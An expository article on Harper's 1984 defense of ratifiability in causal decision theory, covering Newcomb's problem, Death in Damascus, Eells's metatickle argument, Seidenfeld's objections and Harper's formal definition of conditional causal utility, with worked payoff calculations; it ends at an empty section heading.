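# Harper's defense of ratifiability in causal decision theory against Eells and Seidenfeld

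## Two decision theories and the 1984 symposium

Decision theory studies which of the available acts it is rational for a person to choose, given what they believe and want. Its standard rule is to maximize expected utility. The agent lists the states the world might be in and assigns each combination of act and state a utility, which is a number for how good the outcome would be. The agent then averages the utilities for each act, weighting each state by its probability, and picks the act with the highest average.

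Since the 1970s philosophers have disagreed about which probabilities belong in that average. Evidential decision theorists use the probability of each state given that the agent performs the act, so an act scores well if performing it would be good news. Causal decision theorists count only what the act can bring about. William Harper, a philosopher at the University of Western Ontario, helped found the causal theory. At a 1984 symposium he defended it with an added requirement called ratifiability, which says that a rational choice must still look best on the assumption that the agent makes it.

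### Newcomb's problem

The dispute began with a puzzle that Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, in plain view, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if the forecast was that the agent would take that box alone. The agent knows all of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out the payoffs:

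| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box alone | $1,000,000 | nothing |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one. One act *dominates* another when it has the better outcome in every state, and according to the principle of dominance, an agent should never choose a dominated act. By this principle, the agent should take both boxes.

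Dominance, though, is a safe guide only where the act does not influence which state obtains. In an example from the same encyclopedia entry, a student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he may as well not study. The reasoning is bad because studying changes his chance of passing. Newcomb's problem appears to meet the condition of no influence, since the predictor acts before the agent chooses.

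Now calculate expected utility the evidential way. Write P(S|A) for the probability of state S conditional on act A, meaning the probability that both hold divided by the probability of A, and u(A,S) for the utility of doing A in state S. The *evidential expected utility* of an act is

V(A) = Σ P(S|A) u(A,S),

where the sum runs over all the states. Let utility equal dollars, and let the predictor be right 99% of the time whichever act the agent chooses. Then

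V(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

V(two boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000.

V is much higher for taking one box. With these payoffs, it stays higher as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

For states that the act cannot influence, the *causal expected utility* of an act is

U(A) = Σ P(S) u(A,S).

The only change is that the probability of the state no longer depends on the act. Let p be the agent's probability that the million is in the box. Then

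U(one box) = 1,000,000p

U(two boxes) = 1,001,000p + 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000,000p + 1,000.

Two boxes come out ahead by exactly 1,000 whatever p is, so on this calculation maximizing expected utility and following dominance agree.

The formula for U applies only to states the agent cannot influence, which excludes "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong". Because the prediction is already fixed, switching between one box and two changes whether it is right. Without this restriction, one could give these two states probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 for both acts, and the formula would yield 990,000 for one box and 11,000 for two, the same as the evidential figures.

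Robert Stalnaker proposed the causal calculation in a 1972 letter to David Lewis. Gibbard and Harper developed it in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978), where they named the two quantities V and U. In their version, the weight on a state S is the probability of the conditional "if I were to do A, then S would obtain." Where A has no influence on S, that probability is P(S), which gives the simpler formula above. Lewis and Brian Skyrms soon built versions of causal theory that don't use such conditionals. All of these versions, including Gibbard and Harper's, recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

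Newcomb's predictor is unrealistic, but more ordinary cases share the problem's structure, in which an inferior act is a sign of a good state without helping to cause it. A medical condition and a pleasant habit might share a cause, so that the habit is a symptom and giving it up would do nothing for one's health. The Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two isolated players each choose whether to cooperate, can have the same structure. In *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, Harper (1986) uses payoffs of 3 each if both cooperate, 2 each if neither does, and 10 for a lone defector against 0 for the partner. Defecting dominates, but if the players are psychological twins, each can treat cooperating as near-certain evidence that the other cooperates too, so V is about 3 for cooperating and about 2 for defecting.

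One-boxers tend to get the million, which is an obvious point in their favor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal theorists reply that the problem is unusual because the predictor rewards irrationality. The contents of the boxes are fixed before the agent chooses, so even an agent who gets the million would have received $1,000 more by taking both. Neither side has persuaded the other on this point.

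### Death in Damascus

In Newcomb's problem, U favors the same act whatever the agent believes about the box. The causal theory seems less satisfactory when the better act depends on what the agent believes and that belief depends on the act. Gibbard and Harper raised such a case in the paper that introduced the theory.

A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man buys a camel and flees overnight to Aleppo, where Death knocks on his door the next day. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because he knew their appointment was in Aleppo. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, traces this version to Somerset Maugham's 1933 play *Sheppey*, and related stories to the ninth century or earlier.

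Gibbard and Harper turned the tale into a decision problem by adding an appointment book. The book lists a city and a time for each person, and a person dies if and only if he is in that city at that time. Death's office compiles the book weeks in advance from highly reliable predictions, so nothing the man does now can change his entry. He knows this, and he takes his being in Damascus tomorrow as strong evidence that the book lists Damascus, and his being in Aleppo as strong evidence that it lists Aleppo.

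Harper sets the utility of meeting Death at −100 and of a reprieve at 0:

| | Book says Damascus | Book says Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | −100 | 0 |
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | −100 |

Neither act dominates. If the man assigns probability q to the book saying Damascus, then U(stay) = −100q and U(go) = −100(1 − q), so going is better when q is above one half and staying is better when it is below.

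Suppose the book is right 99% of the time and the man decides to stay. His decision is evidence about what the book says, so q rises to 0.99. Staying is now worth −99 to him and going only −1, so he ought to go. If he decides to go instead, q falls to 0.01, the two values swap, and he ought to stay. Each act is *unstable*, meaning that it looks worse than an alternative once the agent assumes he will choose it. If the man recalculated each time he leaned toward one city, he could keep changing his mind indefinitely.

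Evidential theorists do not have this problem. V is −99 for each city, so the two options tie. The causal theorist's instability remains even without the tie. Harper also considers a version in which the man's mother lives in Damascus, so that a visit adds 5 to both outcomes of staying. V is then −94 for staying and −99 for going, and the evidential theorist stays. For the causal theorist, going still looks far better on the assumption that he stays (−1 against −94), and staying looks far better on the assumption that he goes (4 against −99). Reed Richter took this contrast to show that evidential theory is clearly superior.

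### Ratifiability and mixed acts

The idea that an agent should test a choice by supposing it already made came from evidential decision theory. Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* was the standard statement of that theory, and Jeffrey had designed its system to do without causal notions. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, recounts that examples like Newcomb's problem convinced Jeffrey that the act with the highest V is not always the one to choose. In the book's 1983 second edition, he added a requirement meant to screen out the bad choices from within his own framework. His slogan for it, which he labeled romantic, was "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen" (quoted in Sobel 1986, *Metatickles and Ratificationism*).

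On this idea, an option is ratifiable if no alternative has a higher expected utility on the hypothesis that the agent will finally choose that option. Skyrms calls such an option "optimal if chosen". Applied informally to Newcomb's problem, this test is passed only by taking both boxes. An agent who has decided on one box is confident that the million is there, and so expects that taking both would yield an extra $1,000. An agent who has decided on both boxes is confident that the opaque box is empty, and so has no reason to leave the $1,000 behind.

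This intuition needed a definition, because the verdict depends on how one compares the alternatives after supposing the decision. Jeffrey wanted to compare them using evidential probabilities alone, but before the second edition appeared he had come to think that his version failed in some cases. Harper thought that causal utility was the natural way to compare them.

In Death in Damascus, too, ratifiability gives the agent little help, because neither city is a ratifiable choice and the requirement therefore rules out every option. Harper responded by looking for more options.

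So far every option has been a *pure act*, either staying or going. In a *mixed act*, the agent chooses among pure acts at random, with fixed chances. The man might toss a fair coin to pick the city, or roll a die and stay only on a six. A pure act is the special case in which one option has a chance of 1. Game theorists call mixed acts mixed strategies and had long relied on them in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss and an opponent can exploit a predictable player.

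The utility of a mixed act in a given state is the average of the pure acts' utilities in that state, weighted by their chances. If the man stays in Damascus with chance x, his expected utility is −100x if Death looks for him there and −100(1 − x) if Death looks in Aleppo. With a fair coin, both figures are −50, so where Death looks no longer affects the man's expected utility. The calculation relies on Harper's explicit assumption that Death can predict which mixed act the man adopts, but not how the coin will land.

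### The symposium

The Philosophy of Science Association held a session on causal decision theory at its 1984 meeting and published the papers in its proceedings the following year. Ellery Eells, of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, gave the main paper. Teddy Seidenfeld, a philosopher who works on the foundations of statistics, commented on it, and Harper commented on both.

In *Causal Decision Theory* (1985), Eells wanted evidential theory to give the same answers as causal theory, including two-boxing, without any causal machinery. Sobel quotes his thesis that, for an agent who suitably monitors his own deliberation, "evidential decision theory will deliver correct prescriptions." The agent's knowledge of his own beliefs and desires, a *metatickle*, was supposed to serve the purpose that causation serves in causal theory. Armendt, in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988),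 calls Eells the most thorough defender of the view that causal theory is superfluous.

Seidenfeld defended the plain rule of maximizing conditional expected utility, V, and saw no new flaw in it. Harper lists him, with Isaac Levi and Terence Horgan, among those who argue that with a perfect predictor, Newcomb's problem reduces to a choice between a million dollars and a thousand.

In *Ratifiability and Causal Decision Theory*, Harper (1985) kept causal expected utility but restricted the options it applies to. Weirich (1986), in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, describes the proposal as combining the causal rule with Jeffrey's ideas about ratifiability and the mixed strategies of game theory. The agent first discards every option that is not ratifiable, then takes the remaining option with the highest causal expected utility. In Death in Damascus, the only option left is to let the coin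 decide.

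## Metatickles and the attempt to make the two theories agree

Eells's argument grew out of a simpler defense of evidential theory, often illustrated with smoking. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) gives the usual version, in which a gene causes both lung cancer and a liking for cigarettes, and smoking itself is harmless. Causal theory implies that anyone who enjoys smoking should smoke. Evidential theory seems to imply that they should abstain, because smoking would be evidence that they have the gene.

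Suppose the pleasure of smoking is worth 1 and cancer −100. Suppose also that 20% of people who crave cigarettes get cancer, compared with 2% of people who don't, and that nearly everyone with the craving smokes while nearly everyone without it abstains. If an agent ignores whether he has the craving, V is about 1 − 20 = −19 for smoking and about −2 for abstaining. But he can surely tell whether he has it. If he does, his risk is 20% whether or not he smokes, so V is −19 for smoking and −20 for abstaining. If he doesn't, the figures are −1 and −2. In both cases V is higher for smoking by 1, which agrees with causal theory.

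The craving is what philosophers call a *tickle*, a sensation that already gives the agent any information about the state that his act could give him. The name comes from a fanciful version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent feels a tickle in his left little finger exactly when the million is in the box (retold in Huttegger 2023, *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*). Once he has checked his finger, he learns nothing more about the box from his choice.

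### Eells's argument

In most problems of this kind, the agent has no helpful sensation. Eells thought that a rational agent always has a substitute, the metatickle, which is his knowledge of his own beliefs and desires.

Neither the act nor the state causes the other, so Eells supposes that they go together because they share a cause. In Newcomb's problem, this would be whatever feature of the agent's mind the predictor relies on. He then assumes that the common cause can lead a rational agent to an act only by giving him beliefs and desires that make the act look best, not by altering his decision rule. The argument also requires the agent to believe this about himself and to know his own beliefs and desires.

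Write C for the presence of the common cause, A for the act and T for a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires. Khan sets out the derivation. Since C affects the act only by way of T, it makes no further difference once T is given:

P(A|T and C) = P(A|T and not C).

The agent is certain of T, so it can drop out:

P(A|C) = P(A|not C).

Probabilistic independence is symmetric, so the act is no evidence about C either. The act was evidence about the state S only because it was a sign of C, so P(S|A) = P(S). This makes V and U equal, and the evidential theorist therefore also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

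The agent need not begin with all this self-knowledge. Sobel describes how the agent was supposed to acquire it. He calculates V for each act, leans toward the better one, treats his leaning as evidence about the state, and recalculates until his beliefs, values and inclinations stop changing. Eells held that by then the agent would regard the states as independent of any act he believed had no influence on them.

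The argument so far concerns choices, but people sometimes fail to do what they have chosen. In *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, Armendt discusses Bas van Fraassen's case of two psychological twins in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each believes that if he slips, choosing to defect but ending up cooperating, the other will probably slip too. Because the agent's beliefs and desires do not produce the slip, knowing them does not stop his act from being evidence about his twin's act, and V again favors cooperating.

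To exclude such cases, Eells needs slips to be symmetric. Whatever the other prisoner does, the agent must think himself as likely to choose cooperation and slip into defecting as to choose defection and slip into cooperating. Eells and Elliott Sober argued that, to the extent that an agent believes otherwise, standards of rational choice do not apply to his problem. Armendt replied that choosing is pointless only if the asymmetry is so extreme that the agent would do the same thing however he deliberated. This seems right, since a person with a slightly unreliable hand still has a decision to make.

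### Seidenfeld's objections

At the symposium, Seidenfeld attacked the idea that an agent could learn something by calculating V. The theory assumes a *coherent* agent, whose degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. Those laws give every mathematical truth a probability of 1.

Seidenfeld's example was the square root of 2. Its third decimal digit is 4, since 1.414² = 1.999396 and 1.415² = 2.002225, which puts the root between 1.414 and 1.415. Someone who has not done the multiplication might give this a probability of one tenth. That person is incoherent, and would sell for ten cents a bet that is certain to cost him a dollar. A coherent agent gives it probability 1 from the start and learns nothing from the multiplication.

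The same holds for V, which follows mathematically from the agent's probabilities and utilities. If he is coherent and knows what those are, he learns nothing new by calculating V. The calculation therefore cannot change his opinion about what is in the box, and Eells's cycle of calculating and revising never starts.

Real people do learn from arithmetic. Eells's symposium paper cites work by Ian Hacking and Daniel Garber on agents who are not certain of every logical truth, and such agents could learn from a calculation. But they would not be the fully coherent agents of standard evidential theory, which Eells was trying to defend without revising.

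Seidenfeld's other objection concerned self-knowledge. If the agent knows his probabilities and utilities, and knows that he will maximize V, then he already knows which act he will choose. He gives that act a probability of 1 and every other act 0, and he has nothing left to decide. Worse, V is undefined for the acts he rejects, because calculating P(S|A) involves dividing by the probability of A, which is 0 for those acts.

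Eells could answer that the agent comes to know himself gradually and becomes certain of his act only when deliberation ends. But then he must get new information during deliberation, and the obvious source is the calculation that Seidenfeld had just ruled out. The two objections are therefore stronger together. Philosophers still disagree about whether an agent can assign probabilities to his own acts while deciding among them. Eells assumed that he can, as does Huttegger.

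### The Popcorn Problem

If Eells was right that deliberation makes the states independent of the acts, then V must favor any act that dominates. Sobel asked what happens when no act dominates.

A man in a movie theater wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. He also believes that whenever there is popcorn, and only then, the theater flashes the word on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice. He thinks himself highly suggestible, so he is nearly sure that he will go to the lobby only if the signal prompts him. Sobel ranks the four outcomes in words, from very good to very bad. With illustrative numbers they might be:

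| | Popcorn | No popcorn |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the lobby | 10 | −10 |
| Stay seated | −5 | 0 |

Let the probability of popcorn be 0.02 overall, 0.99 if he goes and 0.01 if he stays. Then

U(go) = 0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × (−10) = −9.6

U(stay) = 0.02 × (−5) + 0.98 × 0 = −0.1

V(go) = 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−10) = 9.8

V(stay) = 0.01 × (−5) + 0.99 × 0 = −0.05.

Under evidential theory he should go to the lobby, but under causal theory he should stay in his seat. Sobel thinks staying is plainly the sensible choice for someone nearly certain that there is no popcorn.

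Deliberating further only entrenches the difference. The evidential agent sees that he is inclined to go, takes this as a sign that there is popcorn, and becomes more inclined to go. Suppose the evidential link between act and state finally disappears, as Eells said it would. By then he is nearly sure that there is popcorn whether he goes or not. Going still has the higher V and, given his new beliefs, the higher U as well. The two formulas therefore agree, but on an act that he had excellent reason to avoid when he began. A causal agent with the same initial beliefs would have leaned toward staying, become even surer that the popcorn was gone, and stayed.

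Sobel suspected that Eells would have given up on tickles much earlier if he had not concentrated on problems with a dominant act. Three years later, Eells replied in *The Popcorn Problem* that the case is not a counterexample to evidential theory or to his account of deliberation.

Sobel's example has a weak point. The man knows that he is leaning toward the lobby because he calculated V, so his leaning is poor evidence of a hidden signal. If he discounts it, the probability of popcorn remains 0.02, and staying maximizes V as well as U. Sobel mentions another version, in which the manager predicts who will come and stocks popcorn accordingly. This version avoids the difficulty because a good enough manager could foresee the calculation too. But then a man who knows that he maximizes V has real grounds for expecting popcorn, so it is less obvious that going is a mistake.

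Sobel (1991), in *Non-dominance, third person and non-action newcomb problems, and metatickles*, later granted that Eells's general position was plausible. But he argued that ideal evidential and causal agents would still act differently in some problems without a dominant act, and would hope for different things in some cases where the agent has no action to take or where somebody else is acting. The difference in hopes matters if a theory of rational choice ought to fit with a theory of what it is rational to want.

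### The Nice Demon

Skyrms looked for a general result about whether V and U must agree by the time an agent decides. The two cannot be compared directly at the moment of decision, because V is undefined for any act with a probability of 0. Skyrms therefore compared U at that moment with the values V approaches just before it.

He imposed two conditions on deliberation. The probability of each state given each act must change continuously, and the agent must remain coherent over time, so that no series of bets he considers individually fair can guarantee him a loss. Skyrms proved that no model of deliberation meeting these conditions makes V and U agree in the limit from every coherent starting point.

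One counterexample is enough to prove this. A nice demon has predicted the agent's choice and arranged to reward him if the prediction is correct. The reward is 1 for act 1 and 2 for act 2. The agent is certain that the demon is right, and begins with these probabilities for the four combinations:

| | Demon predicted act 1 | Demon predicted act 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | pays 1, probability 0.9 | pays 0, probability 0 |
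| Act 2 | pays 0, probability 0 | pays 2, probability 0.1 |

The zero probabilities of a mismatch between act and prediction can never rise. Suppose the probability of a mismatch later rose to 0.05. At the start, the agent would consider zero a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if there is a mismatch, so a bettor could get it from the agent for nothing. The bettor could later sell it back for five cents. The agent would then lose five cents whether or not there was a mismatch, and a coherent agent cannot be open to a sure loss.

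Throughout deliberation, then, the agent remains certain that the prediction matches his act. V is 1 for act 1 and 2 for act 2 at every moment before the decision, so those are also the limiting values. If he settles on act 1, he becomes certain that the demon predicted act 1, and U is 1 for act 1 and 0 for act 2. If he settles on act 2, U is 0 for act 1 and 2 for act 2. In both cases, V gives the rejected act a higher value than U does, so the two never coincide.

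Here, the difference in the value of a rejected act affects what the agent does. At first U is 0.9 for act 1 and 0.2 for act 2, so a causal agent leans toward act 1, grows more confident that the demon predicted it, and collects 1. An evidential agent chooses act 2 and collects 2. The Nice Demon therefore counts against Eells's claim that the two theories agree, but not against evidential theory itself.

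Skyrms thought Eells might answer the problem by denying that a suitably rational agent could start with probabilities like these. He also proved a result that supports this idea. If an agent knows that he will maximize expected utility after deliberating, and knows how he would break any tie, then he knows in advance that he will choose a ratifiable act.

In Newcomb's problem with a predictor whom the agent considers infallible, only taking both boxes is ratifiable, so by this reasoning the agent must already be certain that he will take both and that the opaque box is empty. One-boxing then has a probability of 0, which leaves V undefined for it. V can no longer recommend one-boxing over two-boxing, so the two theories do not conflict for an agent with enough self-knowledge.

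Skyrms's proof helps Eells less than it first appears to. The expected utility in the proof is U, so the agent who escapes the conflict already knows that he will choose as causal theory recommends. The result does not lead an evidential agent to take both boxes by his own rule. It also removes the conflict by leaving the agent nothing to decide, which is just what Seidenfeld complained of.

In some problems nobody can have this much self-knowledge. Skyrms describes a mean demon who predicts the agent's act and punishes him if the prediction is right, with a penalty of 50 for act 1 and 100 for act 2. Neither act is ratifiable, as in Death in Damascus, so the agent cannot know that he will choose a ratifiable one. If he does not know how he would break a tie, he can still know that he will maximize U, but only if he gives act 1 a probability of two thirds, which makes the U of both acts equal.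 He then cannot infer which act he will choose from knowing that he will maximize U.

### Huttegger's reconciliation

Philosophers disputed whether deliberation leads to independence at all before the symposium. Huttegger reconstructs a model that Skyrms published in 1982, in which the agent's probability of taking both boxes rises whenever V is higher for taking both and falls whenever V is higher for taking one. The model represents growing self-knowledge by having the difference between the probability of the million given one box and its probability given two boxes shrink to zero as the agent becomes certain of either act.

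With the usual payoffs, the two acts have equal V when the gap is exactly 0.001, because 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000. An undecided agent starts with a large gap and moves toward taking one box. As he grows surer that he will take one box, the gap narrows, and he stops when it reaches 0.001. If he moved any further, taking both boxes would have the higher V, and he would move back. He remains almost sure of taking one box but, in Skyrms's words, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts." Only an agent who is already close to taking both boxes ends up doing so.

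Eells replied in 1984 with a different rule for how inclinations change, and he added an urgency to act that helps the agent avoid indecision as time runs short. Huttegger objects that a tendency to hurry or delay is not part of the agent's preferences among outcomes. Eells had in effect proposed a new decision theory. Huttegger also doubts that urgency alone would favor two boxes over one.

His own model keeps Skyrms's rule that inclination follows V, but the gap shrinks as deliberation goes on, however undecided the agent is. When the gap reaches 0.001 and the two acts tie, the agent keeps examining his attitudes. The gap falls further, taking both boxes then has the higher V, and he becomes certain that he will take them. This happens from almost any starting point, regardless of exactly how the gap closes.

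The model assumes that the gap closes, which is the core of Eells's original claim. Huttegger accepts that it sometimes won't. An agent may believe that the predictor knows more about how he makes decisions than he can discover by reflection, and he may then take only one box. Huttegger restricts the reconciliation to agents who act with *integrity*, meaning that their choices depend only on their beliefs, their desires and a decision rule they endorse.

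An agent who starts out certain that the predictor is infallible assigns zero probability to taking both boxes and finding the million. By the betting argument from the Nice Demon, coherence also requires that probability to stay at zero. The gap therefore stays at 1 as long as both acts remain possible, which fits Seidenfeld's view that no metatickle changes the case of an infallible predictor.

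David Lewis granted that the tickle defense keeps fully rational agents out of Newcomb problems, but he objected more broadly that decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational and do not know their own minds. Huttegger answers that two theories should be compared in their best versions, and that less than ideal agents have trouble applying causal theory too. This reply is fair if the question is which theory sets the right standard, but it does little to help someone who needs advice now. Eells himself, in a remark that Sobel quotes, considered it desirable for a decision theory to apply to "less sophisticated agents."

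Even for ideal agents, the reconciliation does not carry over easily to Death in Damascus. Khan sets the value of survival at 10 and of death at 0, and subtracts 1 for fleeing to Aleppo. Staying and fleeing then have equal V when the probability that Death is in Aleppo if the agent stays, plus the probability that Death is in Aleppo if the agent flees, equals 0.9. In Newcomb's problem the tie depends on the difference between two probabilities, so an agent who starts out favoring one box must pass through the tie as they converge. In Death in Damascus it depends on the sum, which stays constant if the two probabilities move toward each other at the same rate, so whichever act had the higher V at the start keeps it.

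Suppose Death predicts correctly 99% of the time. The probabilities are then 0.01 and 0.99, which sum to 1, so the agent stays. If Death is right only 80% of the time about people who flee, the sum is 0.81 and the agent flees. On James Joyce's account, a causal agent who can randomize would instead flee with a probability a little under one half. Khan finds that Huttegger's agent can reach the same answer only if the probabilities converge along a less direct path and at just the right speed relative to his changing inclinations.

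## Ratifiability as Harper defines it, and his reply on perfect prediction

Eells kept the rule of maximizing V, whereas Jeffrey changed it. Jeffrey's agent still evaluates acts by V, but only on the supposition that he has already made his decision.

For this to work, Jeffrey had to separate a decision from the act that carries it out. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem assumes that he takes one box, and then tries to calculate the V of taking both. He needs the probability of finding the million given that he takes only one box and also takes both, which is undefined because that condition is impossible. If he assumes only that he has *decided* to take one box, there is still a small probability that something will go wrong and he will take both, so V is defined for each act.

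Sobel puts the definition in symbols. Let A* be the final decision to do A, and let V(B|A*) be the evidential expected utility of B, calculated with the probabilities the agent would have if he were certain of A*. In Jeffrey's version, which does not involve causation, A is ratifiable if V(A|A*) is at least V(B|A*) for every alternative B.

He tried it on a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the utilities are years in prison with a minus sign:

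| | Other confesses | Other stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Confess | −4 | 0 |
| Stay silent | −10 | −1 |

Each prisoner takes his own choice as strong evidence of the other's. V is therefore about −4 for confessing and about −1 for silence, so the old rule favors silence, which Jeffrey considered bad advice. If the prisoner supposes that he has decided to confess, he is nearly sure that the other will confess too. Jeffrey also assumes that, once the decision is given, whether the prisoner carries it out gives him no further evidence about the other. Confessing is then worth about −4 and silence about −10, so confessing is ratifiable. If he supposes that he has decided to stay silent, silence is worth about −1 and confessing about 0, so silence is not ratifiable. Jeffrey thus reached the causal theorist's answer without using any causal notion.

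### Correlated slips

The answer depends on the added assumption, which van Fraassen's twins violate. Even after deciding to confess, each is nearly sure that the other will do whatever he himself ends up doing, so he expects that if he fails to carry out his decision, the other will too. If he supposes that he has decided to confess, V is about −4 for confessing and −1 for silence, so confessing fails the test. Silence passes it, and Jeffrey's new rule therefore leads to the same bad choice as the old one.

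The prisoners' slips must be fairly strongly correlated for this to happen. Let r be the probability that the other prisoner slips if the agent does. After a decision to confess, slipping into silence is worth −1 × r − 10 × (1 − r) = 9r − 10, which is better than the −4 from confessing only if r is above two thirds. After a decision to stay silent, slipping into a confession is worth −4r, compared with −1 for staying silent, so silence is ratifiable if r is at least one quarter. If r is between one quarter and two thirds, both acts are ratifiable.

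Jeffrey thought van Fraassen's variant more plausible than his own, but Sobel doubted this. A change of mind does not count as a slip, since the test supposes a final decision. The remaining slips are accidents such as a stroke or a secret dose of truth serum, and it is hard to see why one prisoner should expect to suffer these exactly when the other does. Still, Sobel held that the case counts against Jeffrey's rule as long as it is possible.

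He also had a more natural counterexample, again using the Popcorn Problem. Suppose the man has decided to stay in his seat but finds himself walking to the lobby. The obvious explanation is that the hidden signal has influenced him, which would mean that there is popcorn. With the payoffs used earlier (10 and −10 for going, −5 and 0 for staying), going is worth 9.8 if he has decided to stay, and staying is worth −0.05, so staying is not ratifiable. If he has decided to go, he is nearly sure that there is popcorn whatever he then does. Going is then worth 9.8 and staying about −5, so going is ratifiable. Only going passes Jeffrey's test, even though the man began nearly certain that there was no popcorn to buy.

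Skyrms connects van Fraassen's case to the gap between decision and act. While the probability of the chosen act is below 1, a misleading correlation between acts and states can persist after the decision.

By the time he wrote the later chapter *Decision*, Jeffrey had come to doubt that Newcomb's problem is a decision problem at all. An agent who knows the probability of each state given each act, and of each act given each state, can calculate the probability of each act. If 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers are forecast correctly, and 99% of the forecasts of each kind are correct, the probability that he takes both boxes must be one half. Jeffrey thought that in a real decision, deliberation should be able to change that probability.

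### Beliefs that move and chances that don't

Harper took the causal approach, starting from the *chance hypothesis*, which gives the objective chance of each state for each act. Critics found these hypotheses spooky, along with the counterfactual conditionals in his earlier work with Gibbard. Harper answered that game theory already requires chance hypotheses. If an opponent might toss a fair coin to choose between two options, then "the chance of each is one half" is an ordinary hypothesis about that opponent.

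In an ordinary game the players choose independently. Harper represents this by requiring that each chance hypothesis assign the opponent's options the same chances whatever the agent does. The agent's beliefs about which hypothesis is true can still depend on his act, for example if he thinks the opponent has anticipated him.

Suppose the opponent chooses between two options, L and R, by using one of two spinners. The first lands on L with a chance of 0.9 and the second with a chance of 0.2. The agent begins by thinking the spinners equally likely, so his probability for L is 0.55. He also thinks that an opponent who expected him to do A would probably have picked the first spinner. On the assumption that he does A, his probability for the first spinner rises to 0.8, and his probability for L becomes

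0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76.

If he now asks how he would have done with another act B, he should still use 0.76. Assuming that he does A has changed his opinion about which spinner the opponent used, but comparing A with B changes neither that opinion nor the way either spinner behaves.

The general formula follows the same steps. Write K for a chance hypothesis and C_K(S|A) for the chance that K gives to state S if the agent does A. The causal expected utility of A is

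U(A) = Σ_S [Σ_K P(K) C_K(S|A)] u(A,S).

The inner sum is the chance of S that the agent expects, averaged over the hypotheses. To evaluate B on the assumption that A is chosen, replace P(K) with P(K|A), but use the chances for B:

U_A(B) = Σ_S [Σ_K P(K|A) C_K(S|B)] u(B,S).

By independence, C_K(S|B) is simply C_K(S), so the inner sum becomes Σ_K P(K|A) C_K(S). This is the chance of S that the agent expects on the assumption that he does A. An agent whose beliefs respect the chances gives S exactly that probability, which is P(S|A). The *conditional causal utility* of B is therefore

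U_A(B) = Σ P(S|A) u(B,S).

In U_A(B), the probabilities come from supposing A and the payoffs come from B. An act A is *ratifiable* if U_A(A) is at least U_A(B) for every available act B.

### What the definition changes

Setting B equal to A in the formula gives U_A(A) = Σ P(S|A) u(A,S), which is V(A). Skyrms points out that an act is therefore ratifiable just when its V is at least as high as the conditional causal utility of each rival. On this test, Harper and an evidential theorist agree about the value of the supposed act A but disagree about a rival B, because the evidential theorist evaluates B using probabilities conditional on choosing B, while Harper uses probabilities conditional on choosing A. Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, finds a related convergence in the counterfactual version of causal theory. Once agents update on having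 performed an act, their probabilities for what would result from it collapse into evidential ones.

Harper's definition doesn't need slips, because P(S|A) is defined whenever A has positive probability, and the agent never has to suppose that he does both A and B. Van Fraassen's case is therefore not a problem for it. If the prisoner confesses, the other is nearly certain to confess too, so confessing is worth about −4 and silence about −10. If he stays silent, silence is worth −1 and confessing 0. Only confessing is ratifiable, however strongly the prisoners' slips are correlated.

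In the Popcorn Problem, both acts are ratifiable by Harper's definition. If the man assumes that he goes, going is worth 9.8 and staying about −5. If he assumes that he stays, staying is worth −0.05 and going −9.8. Harper tells the agent to choose the ratifiable act with the highest U, which is −0.1 for staying and −9.6 for going, so the man stays in his seat.

If an agent chooses a ratifiable act and updates his beliefs on having chosen it, that act then has the highest U, because his new U for each act equals its old causal utility conditional on that choice. Skyrms proved that this holds even if the probabilities of states given acts shift during deliberation, provided that they change continuously and the act remains ratifiable for some period up to the decision.

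Halpern (2018), in *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*, says that Jeffrey gave no formal definition of ratifiability. He credits this definition to Harper's symposium paper and reports that Skyrms and later authors used it. Skyrms treats Harper's definition as equivalent to his own, provided the counterfactual in Harper's wording has reasonable truth conditions. He adds that the game theorist Robert Aumann independently arrived at the same notion in 1987.

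Halpern also answers Seidenfeld's complaint about acts with a probability of 0. The definition of ratifiability uses only the probabilities of the states on the supposition of each act, and Halpern would rather take these as given than derive them from a probability for the act itself. An agent can then test an act without first having an opinion about how likely he is to do it.

Harper gives up Jeffrey's hope of managing without causation. Someone has to specify which features of the situation count as states, and the agent must be unable to influence them. Skyrms concluded from this that ratifiability is unnecessary as a cure for Newcomb's problem. Once someone has identified the right states, one can calculate U directly, and U already recommends taking both boxes. But Harper also requires ratifiability for a separate reason, because an agent who commits himself to an unratifiable act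 thereby gets evidence that the commitment is irrational.

It is less clear that Jeffrey's version was ever free of such notions. In *A reconstruction of Jeffrey's notion of ratifiability in terms of counterfactual beliefs*, Shin (1991) formalized Jeffrey's version and showed that a theory of counterfactual beliefs yields the same structure more directly. With suitable restrictions on belief, the evidential and causal theories then coincide.

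### The infallible predictor

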